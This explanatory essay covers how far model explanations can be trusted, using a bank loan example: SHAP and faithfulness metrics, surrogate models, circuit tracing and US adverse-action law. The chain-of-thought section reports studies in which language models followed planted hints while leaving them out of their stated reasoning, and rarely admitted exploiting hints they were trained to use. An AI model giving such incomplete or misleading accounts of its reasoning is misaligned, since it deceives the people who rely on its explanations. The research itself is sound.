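Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because shuffling preserves the sizes of the effects. Part of the problem may be that they used small changes to the inputs, which suit an explanation made of slopes, whereas these attributions are contributions relative to an average.

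The sparseness and complexity metrics gave the damaged version better scores at every level of damage. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, and noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which makes an explanation look more concentrated. But toolkits report them next to faithfulness scores, so a developer could easily take "sparser" to mean "better".

The new test did no better than faithfulness correlation, as its inventors acknowledge. Like every measure of fidelity, it also cannot detect when an explanation credits an effect to the wrong input. If the whole age curve were attributed to the guarantor field, the rebuilt predictions would be exactly as good as before. Noise and shuffling do not reproduce this error, so the experiment does not show which metrics would detect it. A metric that deletes inputs separately should detect it, because deleting the guarantor leaves the model's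 output unchanged.

Selbæk and Hammer also see some support for keeping black boxes. Their black boxes scored 0.917 at predicting real outcomes, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A readable additive model scored 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895. Rudin could draw the opposite conclusion, because the readable model scored only 0.017 lower than the black boxes and its curves are the model itself, so their faithfulness is not in question.

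### When explanation methods disagree

An analyst without a trusted metric might run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always did this, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

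The interviews led to six measures of agreement, most of which compare the k features with the largest attributions. Suppose one method ranks the woman's top three as debts, employment and missed payment, and another ranks them as debts, missed payment and income. They share two of three features, so feature agreement is 67%. Only debts has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 33%. Stricter versions also require the attributions to have the same sign.

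Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets: criminal defendants, German credit applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, which has twenty features, than on the defendant data, which has seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed on 95% of the top regions, but the single-pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

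Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For f = 3a + b with a at 0, the gradient with respect to a is 3, because raising a by 1 would raise the output by 3. Gradient times input, another of the six methods, gives a score of 0, because a currently adds nothing to the output. Both are correct, and an analyst who expected them to match has confused the effect of changing a with its current contribution.

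Few analysts seem to resolve disagreements on such grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose the SHAP explanation in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, which may reflect its popularity more than its merits.

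*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, without judging which explanation is right. Analysts then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement becomes weaker evidence that an explanation is correct, because two methods can share a mistake and the training pushes them towards the same answer whether or not it is right.

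### What an attribution cannot reveal

The two lending rules with identical Shapley values are a small example of a general limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference population:

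Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f

Here, a method is linear if each feature in a model that adds up separate effects gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Two models that use only income might both give an applicant a score of 540 and average 600 across all applicants. Completeness would then fix the attribution of income at −60 in both. But a slightly higher income could raise the applicant's score in one model and lower it in the other, where different scores for people with quite different incomes keep the average at 600. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether a pay rise would help.

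The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose somebody uses an attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given case, such as rising or falling with income. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is there, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that isn't, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin toss does equally well.

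The result assumes that the reference population includes some values outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. The loan model's trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but the income example works just as well with steps.

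Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to worst-case models. For a family of very simple curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested how well attribution methods could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

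SHAP came first in Selbæk and Hammer's test and near the bottom in this one. The two results are compatible because SHAP's attributions contain a good deal of information about what the model predicts for people like those in the data, but much less about how its prediction for one person would change if that person changed something.

Several things remain possible. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour correctly. For a tiny change, the gradient gives the right answer. For anything larger, an analyst can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random runs it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature at all. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the analyst is looking for an effect of size ε within a distance δ, then n runs find it with probability of at least

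1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance for one feature. For ten features that may act together, a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 runs, so the method becomes expensive as questions get broader.

The loan model is easier to query because its score changes only at the thresholds in its trees. Each tree is at most six questions deep, so it has at most 63 questions, and the whole model has at most 37,800 thresholds. If the analysts vary only the woman's income and run the model once between each pair of neighbouring income thresholds, as well as once below the lowest and once above the highest, they will know her exact score at every possible income.

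## Explanations of language models

The bank's analysts can work out exactly how the loan model responds to income because they own the model and its output is a single number. Language models are usually harder to examine, since another company often owns the model and the output is text.

Suppose the bank starts using a language model to check whether letters from applicants' employers confirm a permanent job. The model answers "no" for one letter, and the loan officer wants to know why. The analysts could study a similar model whose parameters are public, or prompt the bank's model to explain its reasoning. If they had the parameters of the bank's model, they could also replace part of it with a network that is easier to interpret.

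### An open model in place of a closed one

Companies that sell access to a language model rarely let customers see its internal computation. Some return the probabilities of the most likely next words, and others return only text. Researchers outside these companies therefore study open models and hope that the results carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well such results carry over. Their surrogate is an existing language model that was not trained to imitate the model it stands in for.

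They compared eleven models from four families: Llama and Qwen, whose parameters are public, and GPT and Gemini, which they could only query. The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a short passage. For each of 3,270 questions, they computed a model's log-odds:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A model that gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20% has log-odds of 1.39. They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change:

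Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

If deleting "She has a permanent contract" moves the model to 50% for each answer, the log-odds fall to 0 and the sentence gets an attribution of 1.39. With S for the surrogate and T for the target model, the two measures of agreement are

prediction agreement = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution agreement = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

Here r² is the squared correlation, which is more lenient than the R² that analysts use for fitted surrogates. A surrogate would score 1 if its log-odds were always double the target's. It would also score 1 if its log-odds were always the negative of the target's, because squaring removes the correlation's sign, although this is unlikely for models trained on similar text.

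Median agreement across all pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. When an open model stood in for a closed one, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. Attribution agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.83 between pairs. Random error doesn't explain the moderate medians, since repeated runs of the same test agreed at 0.91 or better. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, prediction agreement stayed at 0.72 but attribution agreement fell to 0.17. Two models can evidently agree that a letter confirms a permanent job while relying on different parts of it.

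Some of the gap arises because both models are often right. Suppose half the questions have the answer yes, and two models give log-odds of about +2 on those and −2 on the rest, each with its own random variation (standard deviation 1). The models' log-odds are then uncorrelated among questions with the same true answer, but r² over all the questions is 0.64 because both models separate the yes questions from the no questions. This separation doesn't raise r² for attributions, because subtracting two log-odds for the same question cancels the +2 or −2.

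The real data show this effect clearly. Among questions whose true answer was yes, median agreement was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. Among those whose true answer was no, it was 0.41 and 0.43. On questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much better than predictions (0.56 versus 0.21 for yes, and 0.51 versus 0.20 for no). This last comparison is slightly biased against predictions, because it keeps only cases where both log-odds have the same sign, which leaves less variation for the models to share. The 0.72 therefore mostly reflects agreement about the answer. It is weak evidence that two models are confident about the same questions, and even weaker evidence that they have the same reasons for their answers.

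### Why similar attention did not mean similar reasons

An analyst can also inspect the open model's attention weights, which determine how much information each word passes to later ones. But Chlenski and colleagues found that one model's attention predicted another's attributions with a median r² of only 0.002. The attention patterns were similar across the five open models they ran themselves, with a median r² of 0.90. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers matched the others poorly, had much the same attention pattern as the larger Qwen models.

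Attention weights show where information comes from, but not how it affects the answer. For example, "The contract is permanent" and "The contract ends in June" could receive equal attention and push the answer in opposite directions. Comparing attention weights with attributions may also make attention look worse than it is. Attributions can be negative but attention weights cannot, so attention weights could identify every important sentence and still correlate poorly with the signed effects.

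Chlenski and colleagues have better evidence for where the models part ways. Before a model answers, its internal state is a long list of numbers, z, and the log-odds are the product of z with a fixed direction, v, that points from "no" towards "yes". Deleting a sentence moves the state by Δz, so

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(angle between Δz and v).

The size of the movement correlated strongly between models (median r² of 0.84), but its angle correlated weakly (0.20). Suppose v has length 1 and deleting a sentence moves the state of each of two models by 10 units. If the cosine is 0.2 in one and −0.1 in the other, the log-odds fall by 2 in the first and rise by 1 in the second. An analyst who measured only the size of the movement would conclude that the sentence had the same effect in both models.

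Some open models are still good surrogates for explaining some of another model's answers. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for guessing. On the other prompts, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time. Its confidence in its own answer did not help predict whether it had identified the right sentence.

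The experiments covered only tasks with a few fixed answers, and they left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which return no probabilities. If the seller of the bank's model provides probabilities, the analysts can delete sentences from the employer's letter and query that model directly. They need an open model only for questions about the internal computation, where the evidence that it matches the bank's model is weakest.

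### Surrogates for generated text

Log-odds suit a yes-or-no question, but the bank's language model also drafts refusal letters, and a letter has no single score. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapts the idea behind LIME to this case in a method called gSMILE. Like LIME, gSMILE fits a weighted linear model to variants of one input, here a prompt with some of its words altered. Instead of a score, the linear model predicts how far the output moves from the original, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. gSMILE then colours each word of the prompt by its coefficient. Dehghani applied it to versions of GPT, Llama and Claude.

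The fidelity of the linear model is how well it predicts the distances, not the text. A distance measures how much a letter changed but not in what way, so the word "politely" might get a dark colour because it changed the tone of a refusal, when the officer wanted to know what caused the refusal.

The length of the prompt also matters, because a good fit on a short prompt doesn't show that the fit will be good on a long one. Dehghani measured fidelity on the question "What is the meaning of life?", which has six words and therefore 63 possible sets of words to delete. Thirty variants can cover nearly half of those sets, but almost none of the possible sets for an employer's letter of 300 words.

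### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer read its chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language that many models write before the final answer. The model generates these steps in the same way as any other text, so they may not be an accurate record of how it reached its answer.

Researchers test whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a known influence. They ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint toward a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In some prompts, they arranged the example questions so that the positions of the answers followed a pattern, and in others they attributed an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues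 without mentioning them in their reasoning.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to the prompts of two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers could not assume that longer reasoning was more faithful. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

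Young (2026) recounts these earlier results in *Lie to Me* and repeats the test on twelve models with public parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and did not consistently increase with model size.

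DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Such rates therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

The results depend heavily on the judge. Young also classified the same cases with a second procedure, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

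| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

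The professor's opinion is the most acknowledged hint when measured by phrase search, but the second least acknowledged when judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The phrase search counts any reasoning that mentions the professor. Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 a stricter question, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model could mention the professor's view, say it will check it, and then give an unrelated argument for the same answer. That reasoning could count as acknowledgement under the phrase search but not under the stricter test.

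Some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint. The hint about an earlier conversation changed about 11% of answers. If any small alteration to a prompt made a model switch its answer 6% of the time, and a third of those switches happened to land on the hinted option, then 2% of all answers, or nearly a fifth of those counted as influenced, would match the hint by chance. An honest account of the model's reasoning in those cases would not need to mention the hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a tighter design that uses only questions the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are open-ended instead of multiple choice, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

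A rougher keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but brevity could also explain it, since an answer that gives little more than a letter will rarely mention a professor. Either way, a loan officer who sees only the final answer would miss most of these influences.

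### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. If a hint changed a model's answer and the model's written reasoning does not mention it, the reasoning is incomplete, but the steps it does include may still have influenced the answer.

Researchers first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the standard test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. The model was using its written reasoning in those cases, even though the text didn't mention the hint. The reasoning may have had no effect in the cases where the answer stayed the same.

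They also used causal mediation analysis to trace the route by which a hint affects the answer. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. With the hint added, these become x_h and c_h. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average over the questions

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability is 10% with the original question and reasoning. It rises to 30% when the experimenters add the hint but keep the original reasoning, and to 45% when they keep the original question but use the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35, so the hint worked mainly by changing the model's written reasoning.

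With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on every task, even though the reasoning never named the professor. With an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect usually dominated, which is consistent with the model copying the answer and justifying it afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses the same distinction to define faithfulness. Reasoning is faithful, under this definition, when information from the prompt reaches the answer only through the reasoning.

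An indirect effect shows that the model used its reasoning, but not that a reader can rely on that reasoning. For example, an officer whose manager wants an applicant refused might search the file for problems, find a short employment history and refuse on that ground. The employment history did play a part in the decision, but an applicant told only about that would not learn that the officer was looking for problems because the manager wanted a refusal.

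Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that a model may mention the hint if it gets more chances. They sampled the reasoning up to 128 times per question. If n of the samples follow the hint and c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k samples does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance approached 90% with 16 samples and the professor hint. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and for the less conspicuous hints it hardly rose for any of the three.

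The measure is generous because it requires only one of several samples to mention the hint. If 8 of 128 samples mention it, a single sample has a 6% chance of doing so, while a set of 16 has a 67% chance of including at least one that does. The rise shows that the model can mention the hint, but an applicant who receives one explanation still has only a 6% chance of reading about it. Zaman and Srivastava reply that a random process would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the growth they observed differed between kinds. They also acknowledge that only 36% of the mentions their judge reported were real, and that it found only 31% of the real ones. Their results held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

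A model can also mention a hint that it did not use, so mentioning a hint does not prove faithfulness. Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on how the hint looks. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high rate of mentioning planted answer keys would therefore be weak evidence that the bank's model would mention an applicant's foreign-sounding name.

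### A readable network inside the model

The most direct way to check a model's stated reasoning is to compare it with the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. Inside the model, however, they found two calculations running in parallel. One produced an estimate of about 92, and the other determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum must end in 5. Together, these gave 95.

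*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for interpreting language models. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. An MLP is made of neurons, which are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are called features. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.

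Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the model's internal state at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the substitute output are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a₁ + D_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the true MLP output, summed over the layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps the result readable. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of 30 million features were active per token on average.

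The substitute is a surrogate, so its fidelity can be measured. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the prompts. They had chosen difficult prompts, where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, and with tens of thousands of possible tokens, 50% agreement is far above chance. Agreement can be much higher on easier material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on that study's own prompts.

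### Exact matches and skipped steps

The substitute model gives a different answer from the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They keep the original attention patterns fixed and, at each layer, add the difference between the original's output and the substitute's, so that the final output matches the original exactly.

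The bank could do the same with its short tree. If the tree gives an applicant 560 and the loan model gives 540, adding a correction of −20 makes the two agree. Such corrections guarantee a match however poor the tree is, so the match isn't evidence that the tree gives the right reasons. The relevant measure is how much of the final score comes from the corrections rather than the tree.

The researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the words of the prompt activate features, which activate other features and finally the output. The corrections appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the completeness score as the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on important nodes. It defines the replacement score as the share of influence from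 prompt to output that travels along paths with no error nodes.

The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths with no errors at any step. If 90% of the input is accounted for at every step, a four-step path is free of errors only 66% of the time. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A design in *Cross-Layer TopK* reached 0.90 and 0.62. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source version of the method, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 on two small models. These figures come from different models and prompts, so they don't measure progress over time.

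Even a graph with no error nodes would describe the substitute model rather than the original, and the two may reach the same output by different means. Researchers therefore check the graph by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the state as an intermediate step.

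Such checks can also answer questions that a hint test leaves open. In one prompt, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine unaided, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8. The graph shows that it divided the user's 4 by 5, and suppressing the features for either 4 or 5 made 0.8 less likely. The user's suggestion did not affect the answer when the task was to find the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate.

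Across many features, the influence shown in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching features off. The effects of a change matched well one layer later but less well over further layers. The graphs also don't explain how the attention patterns arise, so if a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph may show only that B was the label next to the correct answer, not how the model identified that answer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

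The later research post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes a more specific fault, using a tiny, hand-built network that works in two steps. The first layer compares a with b and c with d, and the second checks whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. Deleting the second layer's only neuron breaks the original network, so the step the transcoder skipped was essential.

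The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. Once a feature is active, letting it contribute to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating new features there. For example, a feature that writes to four layers with a strength of 1 each counts as having a strength of √4 = 2, not 4. In a transcoder for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer showed no such imbalance. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true steps inside GPT-2. A reader of the post objected that the toy transcoder would probably fail on inputs outside its training set, and that this would be a better test of whether the shortcut matters. The bank's guarantor tree failed in the same way on applicants unlike those in the data.

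### One answer or the whole model

A graph backed by changes to the original model would be the strongest of these explanations for the letter that the model rejected, because the changes test the steps behind that answer. The bank could obtain one only if it had the model's parameters, and it would learn little about the next letter. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, not that it is typical. The analysts would have to trace many letters to claim that the model usually reads them in a certain way, and the quarter or so that the method can explain might not resemble the rest.

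An acknowledgment rate is also an average over many answers, while the officer has the explanation of only one. Even when a model's reasoning mentions 75% of planted hints, the officer cannot tell whether the explanation on the screen omits something that mattered. If the analysts suspect that the applicant's name influenced the answer, they can run the letter several times with the original name and several times with a different one, to allow for chance. If the answer reliably changes with the name and the reasoning never mentions it, they have shown that the explanation of this answer is incomplete.

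The analysts could test an open model on a few hundred of the bank's letters and measure how often it picks out the sentence that matters most to the bank's closed model. That rate describes letters of this kind in general. For the rejected letter, they could get a more direct answer by deleting each sentence in turn and querying the bank's model. A letter of twenty sentences takes only 21 queries, one for the full letter and one for each deletion.

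## When a simple explanation conflicts with a faithful one

The bank's analysts can make their surrogate tree match the loan model more closely by adding questions, but each one makes the tree harder to read. Each question also adds a leaf, an endpoint where the tree outputs "accept" or "refuse". The table starts with the two-question tree that agreed with the model on 93% of 1,000 applicants. All figures in the table are invented.

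| Leaves | Questions in the whole tree | Questions on the longest path | Agreement with the model | Refusals reproduced, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 93.0% | 55 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 94.5% | 66 |
| 30 | 29 | 7 | 96.0% | 77 |
| 100 | 99 | 10 | 97.2% | 85 |
| 300 | 299 | 14 | 97.9% | 89 |

The first seven extra leaves add 1.5 percentage points of agreement, and the last 200 add 0.7. A loan officer could keep the 10-leaf tree on a card. Hardly anyone would read the largest tree's 299 questions to learn how the model treats part-time workers, and even that tree misses 11 of every 100 refusals. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studied explanations for spotting fake reviews, describes the same dilemma between faithful explanations that nobody can use and user-friendly stories that are only weakly connected to what the model did.

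### Who should decide where the tree stops

Rudin gives a formula for building readable models that also works for surrogates, much like LIME's complexity penalty. It picks the model f with the lowest value of

share of cases that f gets wrong + λ × size of f,

where λ is the amount of error one would accept to make the model smaller by one term. For a surrogate, "wrong" means that it disagrees with the loan model. If λ is 0.1 percentage points per leaf, the 10-leaf tree wins with 5.5 + 1.0 = 6.5. At 0.05 points the 30-leaf tree wins, and at 0.01 points the 100-leaf tree does.

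λ expresses how many wrong explanations people should accept in return for a shorter tree, so it can't be determined from the data. The analysts should not set it alone, because they don't suffer when an applicant gets a wrong reason and they are poor judges of what other people can read. It is better to have the staff who answer to the regulator set a minimum fidelity, and to base a maximum size on simulation tests with actual readers. Suppose the bank's compliance department requires correct explanations for at least 80 refusals out of 100, and officers can't follow a tree with more than 30 leaves. No tree in the table meets both limits. The bank should then look for another kind of explanation, or another model, instead of relaxing both limits to reach a compromise.

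The limits also depend on what the tree is for. For an officer who wants a rough idea of the model, 94.5% agreement is enough. It is not enough for a refusal letter, because an explanation that is right about most other people doesn't help an applicant if it is wrong about them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives two purposes for such letters in the United States, both of which a false reason defeats: making lending decisions transparent, and helping protect applicants against discrimination by forcing lenders to specify their reasons.

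### What American credit law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Its detailed rules are in Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons. It is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

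The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

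The commentary only advises lenders on how many reasons to give, but it requires the reasons to be accurate. On a plain reading, then, a lender with six principal reasons should list all six. Regulation B keeps letters short by letting lenders leave out how each reason affected the decision, and it makes no exception for reasons that are only approximately right.

If the bank refused the woman a loan because of the blank box on her form, its letter would have to give length of employment as a reason. The bank could not write "incomplete application", because the commentary rules out that reason when a lender had enough data to decide and did so. Someone with six years in the same job would probably query the stated reason at once, although the letter would not have to reveal that the bank had recorded zero.

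The commentary accepts two ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and list the factors with the largest shortfalls. These invented points come from a simple scorecard:

| Factor | Applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
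| Debts | 40 | 60 | 85 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 45 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Income | 55 | 50 | 70 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls furthest short on length of employment (35 points, against 20 for debts). Compared with everyone, she falls furthest short on debts (45 points, against 40 for length of employment), and income becomes a fourth reason even though she earned more points for it than people who got loans. Either list is acceptable under the commentary. The comparison with people who just passed would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what kept her below the cut-off.

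Both methods work only if each factor has its own points. The loan model's 600 trees combine the factors, so the bank would first have to use a method such as SHAP to divide the score among the forty inputs. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but the bank can't apply those two without separate points, so it has nothing to compare its results with.

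### The withdrawn circulars and what has followed

The CFPB addressed such models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. Under Circular 2022-03, as summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, lenders that use complex algorithms, including machine learning, in any aspect of their credit decisions must still give specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms. According to the fuller text in NASCUS's *Oct. 6* (2023), lenders may not rely on the checklist if its reasons do not "specifically and accurately indicate" the principal reasons. The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB circular on AI credit denials at odds with existing law* (2023) that the bureau had contradicted existing law and had not consulted the public.

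Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but decided that it should not enforce or rely on the documents (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*). NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains to lawyers how they can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation.

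The withdrawal probably changed less than it seems to have. The commentary already requires accurate reasons, and it is not on the list of withdrawn documents. The withdrawal did remove an explicit warning to lenders that this requirement covers machine learning, which was also a convenient text for applicants to cite. Other parts of Regulation B are less settled. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) reports that two organisations sued in October 2026 because the bureau had eliminated or narrowed three of its protections.

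Bank supervisors have added little on explanations. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after its term for what most people call AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework covers credit decisions but creates no new supervisory expectations for banks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint by the campaign group Better Markets that the framework ignores the risk of models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would add more than the guarantee, because Regulation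 B already entitles applicants to reasons and an auditor could check whether those reasons are true.

Colorado has chosen a different remedy. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Although a list of forty values would not show how the model weighed them, the woman would find "0 years" in it.

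### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin would avoid the whole conflict by not using black boxes for decisions like these. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation that matched a black box completely would be the model itself, and nobody would need the black box.
2. Any explanation simpler than the model is therefore wrong somewhere, and wrong explanations mislead people.
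3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use models that people can read.

The claim about complete explanations is correct for surrogates. If a 10-leaf tree matched the loan model on every possible applicant, the bank could replace its 600 trees with that one. But a narrower statement can be short and still exactly true. "With six years of employment, your score would have been 601" is true of model 7, though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Regulation B similarly requires a few true statements about one decision, so a lender may be able to comply even though no short surrogate is perfect.

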